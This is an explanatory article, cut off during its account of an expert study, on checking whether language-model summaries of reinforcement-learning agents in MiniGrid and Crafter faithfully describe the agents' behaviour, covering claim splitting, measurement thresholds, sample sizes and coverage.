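# Testing whether text summaries of a reinforcement-learning policy match the agent's behaviour

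## What a policy summary is and what makes one faithful

A policy summary is a short text that describes how a reinforcement-learning agent behaves across many situations. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number as a reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring in more reward. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. The policy is usually a neural network, so the rule exists only as a long list of numbers, which nobody can read as a strategy. A language model can go through records of the agent at work and describe its strategy in ordinary sentences, but the description may not match how the agent actually behaves.

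A policy summary is a global explanation, meaning that it describes the policy as a whole, whereas a local explanation accounts for one choice of action. Most of the policy summaries covered in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) consist of selected recordings or critical moments. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, for instance, picks moments at which the choice of action matters most for later reward and shows each with a few steps before and after. Such a clip can mislead by leaving things out, but it shows what the agent actually did, whereas a written summary can describe a habit the agent never had. The field has no settled way of detecting this. Of the 238 papers that Saulières counts as explainable reinforcement learning proper, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method, and the survey lists shared metrics among the field's remaining needs.

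### One task, three agents

MiniGrid is an open-source family of small grid worlds for experiments of this kind. The appendix to *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019) describes the world as a rectangular grid in which each tile holds at most one object, such as a wall, door, key or ball. Every object has a colour, and a key unlocks a door of the same colour.

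In the Unlock task, the agent has to find a key and open a locked door. It can move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up an object, drop it, or toggle the object in front of it, which is how it opens the door. The Farama Foundation's official *Unlock* documentation page marks picking up as unused, but that looks like a mistake, since the agent needs the key. An episode is one run of the task. It ends when the door opens or when time runs out, which is after 70 steps in the experiments below.

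The agent sees only part of the grid, by default a window of 7 × 7 tiles. Each tile is given to the policy as three numbers, for the object's type, colour and state. The policy assigns a probability to each action based on the current observation, and the agent draws an action from those probabilities. The policy in this set-up has no memory, so it keeps no record of a key once the key is out of view, and any sentence in a summary that says the agent remembers where things are would be false.

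The agent receives a reward only at the end of an episode. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit) if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. With a limit of 70 steps, opening the door after 20 steps earns about 0.74, and opening it after 60 earns about 0.23. The return is the total reward collected in an episode, so here it equals the final reward.

Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, prepared three agents for Unlock that differ in ways a good summary should reflect. They trained two with PPO, a standard algorithm, one with a wide window and the other with a narrow one. The third picks its actions uniformly at random. The averages below come from 500 episodes.

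| Agent | Observation window | Success rate | Mean episode length | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 7 × 7 | 0.93 | 20.25 | 0.73 |
| Short-sighted | 3 × 3 | 0.77 | 44.43 | 0.41 |
| Random | – | 0.00 | 70.00 | 0.00 |

These figures are consistent with each other. If every failed episode runs to 70 steps, the goal-directed agent's successes take about 17 steps on average and the short-sighted agent's about 37, and putting those lengths into the reward formula reproduces the published returns. The random agent's return has a standard deviation of 0.01 rather than zero, so it must have gone through the door at least once.

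The width of the goal-directed agent's window is less certain than it looks in the table. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier and longer version of the same work, describes an agent that sees every cell in the 180 degrees in front of it, and its appendix gives the window as 11 × 11. The width matters because the summaries contain sentences about how far the agent can see, and anyone grading those sentences needs to know the correct width.

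### How SySLLM turns episodes into text

SySLLM (Synthesized Summary using Large Language Models) produced the written summaries of these agents. It works in a few steps, each of which can introduce errors.

The summariser, the language model that writes the summary, works only from captions, which a program called the captioner produces by turning each observation and action into words. For MiniGrid, the captioner is a set of hand-written rules that list the visible objects with their positions relative to the agent and render the action as a phrase such as "move forward". A typical caption might report a locked door straight ahead and a key to the left. The observation behind it is a 7 × 7 grid of tiles with three numbers each, or 147 in all. Most of these numbers describe floor and wall, so the caption may lose little of value, but the policy had access to all of them during training.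 Suppose the network learned to turn left whenever a wall appears in the far corner of its window, and the captioner skips that corner. The captions would then show an agent turning left for no visible reason, and the summariser could either ignore the habit or make up a reason for it. SySLLM used OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo, which is now several generations old. A current model would surely make fewer mistakes with the same captions, but it could not recover the information they left out.

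The captions go into a buffer of 50 episodes per agent. Each entry holds the episode number, the step number, the two captions and the reward so far. The 50 episodes contain roughly 1,000 steps for the goal-directed agent and 3,500 for the random agent.

Fifty episodes are enough to show an agent's common behaviours but can easily miss rare ones. A behaviour that occurs in one episode in a hundred has a 60% chance of not appearing in the buffer. The goal-directed agent fails more often than that, but a failure rate of 7% still yields only three or four failures in 50 episodes. The full summary of this agent, which Admoni and colleagues print in the appendix to the 2025 version, does not describe any failed episodes and includes the remark that there is no evidence of the agent getting stuck. The buffer may have contained no failures, but the chance of that is about 1 in 40 if the recorded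 agent failed at the average rate.

The prompt, which comes next, contains general instructions, a description of the environment, the buffer and a specification of the output. The environment description covers the goal (opening the door for a reward close to 1), the fixed walls, the list of actions and the 70-step limit. A model needs this context to make sense of the captions, but the context also lets it write a good part of the summary without reading any episodes. If it knows that there is a key, a door and a reward for opening the door, it can guess that the agent looks for the key, picks it up and heads for the door. This guess is correct for the goal-directed agent, so it is hard to notice when the model has guessed instead of using the episodes.

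The random agent's published summary describes unstructured behaviour, with keys picked up and dropped to no effect, so the model did not simply repeat the solution to the task. This is somewhat reassuring, but random behaviour is about as far from the expected behaviour as an agent can get. The harder cases are agents that mostly behave as expected but deviate in some particular way.

One sentence in the goal-directed summary very likely comes from the model's background knowledge. It says that variability in the agent's actions might be exploration, allowing the agent to "discover and adapt to new optimal paths". But the recorded policy was fixed. It samples its actions from probabilities, so they vary, but it learns nothing between episodes. Exploration in that sense happens during training, and the sentence would fit almost any introduction to reinforcement learning.

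The prompt also determines which kinds of claim the summary contains. It includes instructions to comment on the randomness of the agent's actions, and to work out the agent's field of vision and how it influences decisions. The goal-directed summary has one numbered heading on variability and randomness and another on the field of vision. A model given such instructions will write a sentence on each topic whether or not the episodes provide enough evidence to settle it. According to the summary, the agent has a limited range of vision and must move closer to distant objects to detect them. But according to the 2025 version, this agent sees every cell ahead of it, so it finds a hidden key by turning round, not by walking closer.

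Admoni and colleagues revised this prompt several times and describe the revisions in their appendix. The first version produced generic texts, so they added points to focus on, then a clearer structure, then requests for numbers and for comparisons between episodes, along with an instruction to avoid trivial statements. They judged the results by how relevant, specific and clear they were, but not by whether they were true, so the process rewarded detail more than accuracy.

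When a record is too long for the model to read at once, SySLLM splits the buffer into parts that fit, has the model summarise each part, and then has it summarise the summaries, repeating if necessary. Admoni and colleagues needed this for Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, where an episode of their trained agent lasts about 235 steps and the buffer holds only five episodes. At the second level the model has only prose, so if three partial summaries contain the word "often", it cannot recover how often. It can also easily drop a rare behaviour that appears in one part as an exception, and a mistake in a partial summary becomes evidence for the final one.

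The last step is to choose one summary. The same prompt gives a different text each time, so the system generates several candidates (ten in the 2025 version) and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then measures each candidate's distance from the average embedding, dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖, where φ(Tᵢ) is the embedding of candidate i and c is the average over all K candidates. The system ranks the candidates by this distance and chooses the one whose rank is closest to K/2, which with ten candidates is the fifth closest to the average.

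Why not the closest? The reasoning of Admoni and colleagues is that texts near the average tend towards general statements and texts far from it towards details of particular situations, so a candidate in the middle strikes a balance. That is a sensible way to avoid freak outputs. But the agent appears nowhere in the formula. What the rule measures is how typical a text is among texts by the same model from the same captions and the same prompt. An error that originates in the captions or the prompt will show up in most of the candidates and drag the average along with it. One-off slips can get through as well. The chosen summary of the goal-directed agent opens with a reference to 70 episodes, when the buffer held 50. (Seventy is the step limit in the prompt, which may be where the number came from.)

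### Faithful and plausible

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from research on language-processing systems. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its decision. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Their example of the risky case, which is quite close to a policy summary, is a separate component that learns from explanations people wrote and then writes a text about a model's decision after the fact. Such a component is good at producing plausible text, but nothing guarantees that the text is faithful. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the model reached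 it, which may be worse for the judge than having no explanation.

They also argue that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A system could highlight random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, but the highlights would reveal nothing about what produced the answer.

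Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. This seems too strict for policy summaries. A text classifier's reasoning is hidden, but much of what a policy summary describes is observable behaviour, and a person with enough recordings and time can count how often an agent turns right at a wall. The argument does hold for quick impressions. Most participants in the user study by Admoni and colleagues preferred the written summaries to video clips, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

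Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it is true to the model's reasoning. Admoni and colleagues require a policy summary to reflect the actual distribution of behaviours under the policy, without invented strategies. On this reading, a summary is faithful if it is true of what this agent does, not merely plausible to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many existing tests assume that two models make the same decisions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption would allow reasoning to be inferred from behaviour, but taken literally it is doubtful, since two networks could match on every recorded episode for quite different reasons. Most sentences in a policy summary describe behaviour, so the assumption is needed only for those that explain why the agent does something.

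Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that researchers tend to treat it as a yes-or-no property and then refute a method with a counterexample. A counterexample can always be found, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and so will disagree with the model on some inputs. A few hundred words about an Unlock agent, for example, cannot specify its action for every arrangement of 49 tiles. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking instead for which models, tasks and regions of the input an explanation is faithful enough to use. A summary of the goal-directed agent could be accurate whenever the key is in view and worthless otherwise, and knowing that would be more useful than one verdict on the whole text.

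In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, a short account of a doctoral project that includes SySLLM, Admoni (2026) writes that the basic difficulty the work exposed is that as summaries grow more abstract and fluent, it becomes harder to assess whether they reflect the agent's behaviour. For example, "turns right at walls" is easier to check than "shows good spatial awareness", which probably sounds better to most readers.

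### Truth, coverage and specificity

Even when judged only on behaviour, a summary can fail in more than one way. For example, the sentence "The agent moves about the grid and sometimes turns" is true of the goal-directed agent but useless as a summary, for two different reasons.

Coverage is how much of the agent's regular behaviour a summary mentions. A claim is a single statement in a summary that can be true or false of the agent. Each added claim could be wrong, so a writer who cared only about truth would write one safe sentence and leave out nearly everything the agent regularly does. Admoni and colleagues treat the task as finding the text with the best balance of coverage, brevity and fidelity to the record, but they use this as a guiding idea and never compute the balance. Computing coverage would require a complete list of the agent's regular behaviours, which nobody has and which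 would itself be the best summary available. Every practical measure of coverage therefore uses a stand-in, such as the points that human experts noticed.

The sentence also fits the short-sighted agent and the random agent equally well. Specificity is how much better a summary fits its own agent than it fits other agents. The full published summary of the goal-directed agent describes its decisions as "heavily influenced by its immediate field of vision". A published claim about the short-sighted agent uses almost the same words, although one of these agents has more than five times as many tiles in view as the other. Both statements may well be true, since every policy depends on what it observes, but nobody could use them to tell the two agents apart. Admoni and colleagues did ask people to match summaries to videos of agents, a task that depends partly on specificity.

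A check on one of these qualities can miss a complete failure on another. Someone who compares each sentence of a summary with the episodes will find no errors if the summary contains only safe generalities. A summary with one distinctive true detail and six false ones might still score well in a comparison between agents. A summary can also mention every regular behaviour of the agent but describe half of them as the opposite of what the agent does.

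### Four kinds of claim

Claims also differ in what it would take to show them false.

Some claims are about frequency. According to their summaries, the random agent "frequently toggles doors multiple times" and the goal-directed agent takes about 15 to 25 steps when it succeeds. Such claims should be tested by counting, ideally in held-out episodes, which the summariser did not use. As a rough check, the step count is consistent with the performance figures, which imply an average of about 17 steps per success. The same sentence of the summary describes returns as "often nearing the maximum", which is too vague to count. Successes of 15 to 25 steps earn returns of 0.81 to 0.68. Whether those are near the maximum depends on whether the maximum is 1 or the best return possible from a given starting position, and on how close counts as near, so someone has to set a threshold before counting.

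Other claims have the form "when X, it does Y". For example, the published summary of the short-sighted agent describes it as moving forward until it meets an obstacle and then turning. Testing this means checking what the agent did at every step with an obstacle in front of it, and then doing the same for the steps without one. Both sets are needed because the claim is faithful only if the obstacle makes a difference to what the agent does. A random agent with six actions turns left or right a third of the time, so it will often turn at a wall, but it turns just as often when the way is clear.

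Claims about causes and goals go further. The model inferred that the goal-directed agent follows a heuristic of minimising distance to the target, because the agent turns towards a key or door once it has spotted one. In another MiniGrid task, the agent must open a red door before a blue one, and according to the published summary it does so to optimise its reward. Recordings alone rarely show whether such claims are true. If keys and doors are the only objects in the room, an agent that heads for keys and an agent that heads for anything other than floor and wall leave identical records. Telling them apart requires changing the situation, for example by putting a ball in the room, and running the policy again. Admoni and colleagues seem to have been aware of the risk by the time they wrote the prompt for Crafter, which, unlike the Unlock prompt, includes an instruction to describe what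 the agent does consistently instead of speculating about why.

Other claims are about ability, such as that the agent can adjust its path, has good spatial awareness, or struggles with advanced goals. One clear success is some evidence that an agent can do something, but a lack of successes is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the need may never have come up. For example, an agent that always reaches the key by a direct route never shows whether it could get out of a dead end. Testing an ability therefore requires situations that demand it, which may not occur in ordinary episodes. The goal-directed summary ends with a more ambitious claim, that a wider field of vision could improve the agent's performance. No recording of this agent could confirm that, because the claim is about a different agent that someone would first have to train.

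A single sentence often mixes several kinds of claim. The best-known published claim about the goal-directed agent is that it "consistently turns towards the nearest key or door, minimizing distance". This contains a condition (when a key or door is in view, the agent turns towards it), a frequency (consistently) and a goal (to minimise distance). "Nearest" is a further claim, but it adds nothing if the room has only one key. As support, Admoni and colleagues cite the agent's success rate of 0.93 and mean length of 20.25 steps. Those numbers show that the agent is good at the task, but not which way it turns when it sees a key, because an agent could find keys quickly in other ways. Testing the claim about turning requires separating it from the others and looking at the steps where a key was in view.

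## Checking each claim against recorded episodes

The most direct way to test a policy summary is to check each of its claims against recorded episodes. An evaluator splits the summary into single claims and defines each one so that a program can check it against a log of the agent's steps. They then run the agent for new episodes, compute the results, and mark each claim as supported, contradicted or untestable. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) uses similar labels for claims about Crafter policies, but tests the claims by editing the state and rerunning the policy.

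The episodes have to be new because a summariser can mistake a coincidence in its 50 episodes for a habit, and checking against the same episodes would confirm the mistake. Generating new ones in a simulator takes very little computation, since 500 episodes of the goal-directed Unlock agent come to about 10,000 steps. The log should also contain the state of the grid, not just the captions, because if the captioner swapped left and right, the summary would match the captions even though both were wrong.

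The episodes should also come from the same network that the summary describes. Admoni and colleagues trained their MiniGrid agents with three random seeds, and their performance figures cover all three. Each seed probably produced a separate network, so the one described in the published summary may succeed more or less often than the 93% average.

### A method from text summarisation

Researchers who study document summaries have worked with small units of content for two decades. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) introduced the Pyramid method, which compares a summary with several that people wrote from the same documents. An annotator breaks the human summaries into short statements of one fact each and weights each statement by the number of human summaries that contain it. A summary scores well if it contains the heavily weighted statements.

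The Pyramid method measures whether a summary picked the important facts. Later methods use the same kind of splitting to measure whether the summary is true. FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, breaks a generated biography into atomic facts and checks each against outside evidence. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) applies four current methods, including FActScore, that all split the summary and verify the pieces. A typical score is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Language models now do both the splitting and the checking. In *MaxIM* (2026), for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite splits a passage into self-contained sentences with one fact each, and a second model judges in batches whether the source text entails them.

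People who give a single verdict on a whole summary let errors through, though this is quicker than checking each sentence. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four benchmarks in which people had labelled whole summaries as faithful or unfaithful. Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. The researchers had five language models judge each sentence separately and compared the results with the human labels. On two benchmarks, the labels followed the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the usual rule for all five models. On the other two, this held for three of the five. People seem to pass a summary that is mostly right. On the largest benchmark, 14% of the summaries that people had passed contained a sentence that all five models rejected. An annotator reviewed 27 of those sentences and found that 24 were real errors.

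A claim in a summary of a news article is usually supported by a sentence in the article, but a claim that an agent turns towards keys has to be checked by counting what it does over thousands of logged steps. A few lines of code can do this more accurately than a language model reading the log. The closest parallel is checking claims about tables of figures. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, describes a system called VeriFin that translates financial claims into logic and uses a solver to check them against company filings. VeriFin accepted none of 600 false claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

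### Splitting without changing the meaning

Splitting ordinary factual prose into claims works well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, a 2026 comparison of such methods, includes a manual check of 410 automatically extracted claims. All but one were true to the original text, and the extraction missed only three claims.

Policy summaries are probably harder to split, because much of their meaning depends on words such as "when", "until" and "usually". According to its summary, the short-sighted agent moves forward until it meets an obstacle and then turns. Careless splitting reduces this to "the agent moves forward" and "the agent turns", which are true of almost any agent. To prevent this, the splitting prompt in *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), a paper on summarising dialogue, includes an instruction to keep frequency, negation, comparison and condition.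 However, *SoK* found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that the pieces preserve the truth of the original claim.

It is also unclear how far to split a sentence into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York. The sentence splits naturally into one claim per state, but someone could also extract "California exists". Similarly, a sentence about the agent turning towards a key yields "there is a key" and "the agent can turn". Each truism counts as a supported claim and raises the score. It is reasonable to stop splitting when each claim needs its own count.

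Metropolitansky and Larson's program, Claimify, sets a sentence aside if its context does not make its meaning clear. This is sensible for policy summaries too, as long as the sentence still counts in the total as untestable. Otherwise a summary with two clear sentences and twenty vague ones could score 100%. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) handles this by labelling irrelevant, unverifiable and false claims separately and counting none of them as supported. A checker should also test hedged claims as if the hedge were absent, because otherwise a summariser could avoid any test by adding "might". In the goal-directed summary, for example, variability "might indicate" exploration, and the checker should test whether it does.

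### Fixing definitions and thresholds in advance

The claim that the goal-directed agent turns towards a key once it has identified one needs a careful definition before it can be measured. Suppose the key is three tiles ahead and two to the left. The agent can walk forward three tiles, turn left and walk one more, which leaves it facing the key after five actions. If it turns left as soon as it sees the key, it also has to turn right later and needs six actions. So an agent that took the shortest route to the key would often not turn at once. (The position of the door can change this, since the agent has to go there next.) The summary presents the turning as a sign of "minimizing distance", but in this example the shortest route starts with walking forward.

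One workable measure is the share of turns that go towards the key, counting only turns the agent makes while it has no key and can see one off to the side. An agent that acts at random would score 50%. Another is how often an action shortens the remaining route, but that measures skill, and an agent could score well on it while rarely turning at the moment the summary describes.

"Consistently" also needs a numerical threshold. A checker might require 90% of such turns to go towards the key, in at least 90% of episodes. The choice of 90% is arbitrary, but it has to be fixed before anyone sees the results, because 75% can also look consistent to someone who hopes the summary is right. Publishing the measured share along with the verdict lets readers apply a different threshold.

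The word "efficiently" is a bigger problem, because published claims about both trained Unlock agents contain it, although the short-sighted agent takes more than twice as many steps per success. The prompt included a request to comment on efficiency, so the word was likely to appear. A fair definition would compare each successful episode with the shortest possible route from the same starting position, which a simple search program can find in a grid this small. The threshold could be, say, at most 25% more steps than the shortest route.

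Some fact-checkers would discard claims that depend on vague words. The scoring guide in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) treats "Tesla is very successful" as unverifiable and a revenue figure as verifiable. Applied to policy summaries, that rule would remove much of the text, including sentences readers are likely to remember. Setting a threshold for each vague word keeps these claims in the test, but the test then also covers the checker's reading of the word. If two people who have not seen the data write different definitions, and the verdict depends on which one is used, the claim was too vague to be right or wrong.

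### The goal-directed summary, claim by claim

A checker can test some claims in the full summary of the goal-directed agent by Admoni and colleagues against the published figures, but would need the logs to test the others.

| Claim | Measurable definition | Verdict from the published figures |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis covers 70 episodes | Number of episodes in the buffer | Contradicted: 50 |
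| Successes take about 15–25 steps on average | Mean length of successful episodes | Supported: about 16.5 |
| Returns are often near the maximum | Share of successes above a stated return | Depends on the threshold |
| With the key in hand, the agent goes to the door | Share of episodes in which it picks up the key and then opens the door | Supported: about 93% |
| The agent turns towards a key once it is in view | Share of turns towards a key that is off to one side | Undecided without step logs |
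| There is no sign of the agent getting stuck | Share of episodes with a long stretch of no progress | Undecided, but 7% of episodes fail |
| The agent has good spatial awareness | None | Untestable as worded |

The opening sentence's claim about 70 episodes is false but harmless, because it describes the record and not the agent. Under the strict rule for document summaries, this one error would make the whole text count as unfaithful. A separate verdict on each claim is therefore more useful here than one overall label.

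The earlier estimate of about 17 steps per success, or more exactly (20.25 − 0.07 × 70) / 0.93 = 16.5, is within the claimed range of 15 to 25. Admoni and colleagues instead support the claim with the overall mean of 20.25, even though the full summary specifies successful episodes. Both numbers fall in the range here, but for the short-sighted agent, using the overall mean would give 44 steps instead of 37.

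The range of 15 to 25 steps might instead mean that most successes take that long, since an average is a single number. The published standard deviation of the returns, 0.21, allows a rough check. Most of that spread comes from the failures, which earn nothing. Among the successes alone, the standard deviation is about 0.07. Each step lowers the return by 0.9/70, or about 0.013, so 0.07 corresponds to about five steps. If the lengths are roughly bell-shaped around 16.5, only about 60% of successes take 15 to 25 steps, and most of the others are faster. It is unclear whether 60% is enough, because nobody set a threshold. The five-step estimate is also quite uncertain because the published averages are rounded.

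The claim about returns depends even more on the threshold. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the reward for success depends only on the number of steps, so any threshold for the return amounts to a maximum number of steps. The last column uses the same rough bell curve.

| Return that counts as near the maximum | Longest episode that qualifies | Rough share of successes |
|---|---|---|
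| 0.9 | 7 steps | 5% |
| 0.8 | 15 steps | 40% |
| 0.7 | 23 steps | 90% |

Successful episodes take 16.5 steps on average and earn a return of about 0.79. Calling that near the maximum is generous, unless the maximum means the best possible return from each starting position, which someone would have to compute. In the shorter list of insights that Admoni and colleagues drew from the summary, "often nearing the maximum" becomes "near-maximal". Dropping "often" makes the claim stronger.

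The claim that there is "no evidence of the agent being stuck" is harder to judge. It could be true of the 50 episodes in the buffer even if the agent gets stuck in others, but most readers will take it to mean that the agent doesn't get stuck. *SoK* cites an observation by Chan and colleagues that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more from it than the evidence supports.

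A 7% failure rate does not refute the sentence on its own. An agent can fail in Unlock only by running out of time, either because it is going round in circles or because it searches slowly. A checker would have to look at the failures, of which there should be about 35 in 500 evaluation episodes. One definition of being stuck uses the number of actions that a perfect agent would still need to open the door. If the lowest value reached so far in the episode does not fall for 20 steps in a row, the agent counts as stuck. This would catch an agent that keeps turning left and right, one that picks up the key and drops it again, and one that stands at the locked door without a key.

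It would also help to run the agent several times from each starting position where it failed. The policy samples its actions and gives every action a nonzero probability, so in principle the agent can leave any loop, though some loops are harder to leave than others. If the agent fails in nine out of ten runs from the same position, something about that position traps it. If it fails once and succeeds in the other nine, the failure was mostly bad luck, and the sentence in the summary is nearly right.

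### Numbers that do not bear on the claim

Admoni and colleagues compared claims from their summaries with measurements. The 2026 version of their paper has a table with a column called "Quantitative Alignment", which is meant to show the metrics that support or refute each claim. But almost all of the metrics are general ones, such as success rate, episode length and reward.

The only figures given for the claim that the agent turns towards the nearest key or door are the success rate and mean episode length, which don't show which way the agent turns. The problem is clearer in the random agent's entry, where a success rate of zero and episodes of maximum length are given as support for the claim that the agent has no clear strategy. An agent with the clear strategy of turning left at every step would have exactly the same figures.

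Another row lists a success rate of 1.00 as support for the claim that the agent in Lava Gap "jumps gap consistently". In this MiniGrid task, the agent has to pass through an opening in a strip of lava, and MiniGrid agents cannot jump. The phrase may just be a loose description of walking through the opening, but it would mislead a reader who did not know the task, and the success rate would not reveal the mistake.

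To judge whether a number supports a claim, it helps to ask whether the number would have been different if the claim were false. A success rate can pass this test when the rules of the task make success depend on the claimed behaviour. In Unlock, the agent cannot open the door without the key, so a 93% success rate shows that it fetches the key and then opens the door in at least 93% of episodes. In the Dynamic Obstacles task, a collision ends the episode in failure, so a success rate of 1.00 is good evidence that the agent avoids obstacles.

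Research on fact-checking supports this. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complicated claims from Twitter rumours into 1,169 smaller ones and had annotators mark the evidence for each. Splitting significantly improved a language model's verdicts only when each small claim came with its own evidence. When the same general evidence followed every small claim, splitting did not help and often made the verdicts worse. A success rate repeated beside every claim is general evidence of this kind. Akhter and colleagues also found that leaving a small claim undecided harmed the overall verdict less than labelling it confidently and wrongly, which is a good reason for a checker to use "untestable" freely.

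### How many episodes are enough

Claims that something never happens are the hardest to check. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of all episodes, the chance of not seeing it in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. When the behaviour appears in none of the n episodes, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance equal 0.05. That value is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

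Observing 50 episodes without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 6%. With 500 such episodes, the limit drops to 0.6%. A summariser with a buffer of 50 episodes therefore cannot justify the claim that an agent never gets stuck, however carefully it reads them.

The Crafter summaries rest on five episodes per agent. That is too few for the approximation, but the exact formula gives a limit of 45%, so a behaviour absent from all five episodes could still occur in nearly half of all episodes. A behaviour that occurs in 20% of episodes has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of appearing in none of the five. Five episodes are therefore very little evidence for the published insight that the trained Crafter agent is predictable, with low variance across episodes, though it may be true.

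The log contains far more data for claims about single actions, but less than the number of steps suggests, because steps within an episode are related. The room stays the same, and an agent that has started to go round in circles is likely to continue. The standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of steps by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of steps per episode and ρ measures how similar steps from the same episode are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 50 episodes of 20 steps and a ρ of 0.2, 1,000 steps carry about as much information as 208 independent ones. If the agent turned towards the key 90% of the time, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points instead of 2.

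The checker can find a margin of error without estimating ρ. They can draw 50 episodes at random from the 50 in the log, allowing repeats, and recompute the share from those whole episodes. Repeating this a few thousand times and taking the middle 95% of the results gives a margin of error that accounts for the similarity between steps in the same episode. Drawing single steps instead of whole episodes would make the result look more certain than it is.

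Long episodes also cause a problem. The goal-directed agent fails in only 7% of episodes, but each failure lasts 70 steps, so failed episodes account for about 24% of its steps. An agent that behaves well until it gets stuck could look quite erratic in a count of steps but quite reliable in a count of episodes. Both counts would be correct, so the definition has to specify whether the claim is about steps or episodes.

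Checking many claims also produces some false alarms. If a summary contains 20 true claims and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly rejected, the chance of at least one wrong rejection is 64%. A claim that only just fails is worth retesting on a second batch of episodes before calling it false.

In very small environments, a model checker can replace sampling. This program works through every reachable state and computes exact probabilities. Gross and Spieker (2026) use one in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* to define claims precisely. An action is best in a state if no other action gives a higher probability of reaching the goal, and a state is a dead end if that probability is zero. The paper tested language models on questions about these properties in seven small environments. Qwen3.5 answered 85% correctly and Gemma 4 31B 70%, compared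 with 51% for random answers.

Those questions are about the best possible behaviour, so a model could answer them all correctly and still describe a clumsy agent wrongly. But as Gross and Spieker point out, a model checker can analyse a fixed policy in the same way. The Unlock room probably has few enough arrangements of agent, key and door for this to work. The checker would give the exact probability that this agent opens the door in time from each starting position, which would largely settle where it gets stuck. Crafter's generated worlds are far too large for this method.

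### Finding what the summary leaves out

Every check so far starts from a sentence in the summary, so none can detect behaviour the summary omits. To measure coverage, the checker has to list what the agent regularly does in the logs and see which items are missing from the summary.

A simple way to produce the list is to describe each step with a few yes-or-no features. For Unlock, these could be whether a key is in view, whether the door is in view, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether a wall is directly ahead. Four features give 16 possible situations. For each one, a program counts how often the agent takes each action and how many episodes include the situation. The situation and its most frequent action go on the list if the situation occurs in, say, 20% of episodes and the agent takes that action more than half the time. The program can filter short sequences, such as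 picking up the key and then turning round, in the same way.

Some behaviours on the list matter more than others. In *The Pyramid Method*, Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown derive the importance of a content unit from the differences between human summaries. The importance of a behaviour can instead be the share of logged episodes that contain it. If f is that share, coverage is the sum of f over the behaviours that the summary mentions, divided by the sum of f over all the behaviours on the list.

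Suppose an agent goes towards a visible key in 95% of episodes, opens the door after picking up the key in 93%, turns left to search when it sees neither in 50%, and wanders until time runs out in 7%. (The 95% and 50% are invented.) A summary that mentions only the first two behaviours has a coverage of 1.88 / 2.45, or 77%, which is high for a text that someone could write from the rules of the task alone. Adding the failures would raise coverage by only 3 percentage points, but anyone who plans to rely on the agent would want to know about them first, so it is better to list failures separately, whatever their frequency.

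The published summary of the goal-directed agent seems to have this kind of gap. It covers what the agent does at walls and when a key or door is visible, but not which way it turns when it sees neither a key nor a door. This should happen whenever an episode starts with both behind the agent. Because the policy has no memory, its action probabilities are the same whenever the agent sees the same empty view, so the logs would clearly show any preference for turning left or right.

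The list can contain only behaviours that the chosen features can express. If no feature describes the far corner of the window, both the list and the summary will omit a habit of turning left at a wall there, and the coverage score will not drop. Adding features helps, but each new yes-or-no feature doubles the number of situations, and with 50 episodes most situations soon have too few steps to be included.

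## Asking experts, users and language models to judge a summary

Admoni and colleagues relied mainly on people to evaluate the SySLLM summaries, because a program can count only what someone has defined for it. A person watching the agent may notice a habit that nobody thought to define, and can also judge whether a phrase such as "survival-oriented strategy" suits the agent.

### The expert study

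Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students who had trained and evaluated reinforcement-learning agents in their own research. Each student watched a 120-second video per agent, then wrote a summary of its behaviour. Experts 1 to 3 covered the goal-directed and short-sighted Unlock agents, and Experts 4 to 6 covered one agent in each of four other MiniGrid tasks. Three experts also covered the two Crafter agents. They are Experts 1, 2 and 6 in the text but 7 to 9 in the results table. Nobody assessed the summary of the random Unlock agent.

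The experts' instructions, printed in the 2025 version by Admoni and colleagues, are almost identical to the model's prompt. They include the same requests to comment on randomness and work out the agent's field of vision, and they require at least 100 words and about five key insights. The researchers split all the summaries into key points by hand and compared the points. They scored a pair 1 if the two points had the same meaning, 0.5 if they partly overlapped and 0 otherwise.

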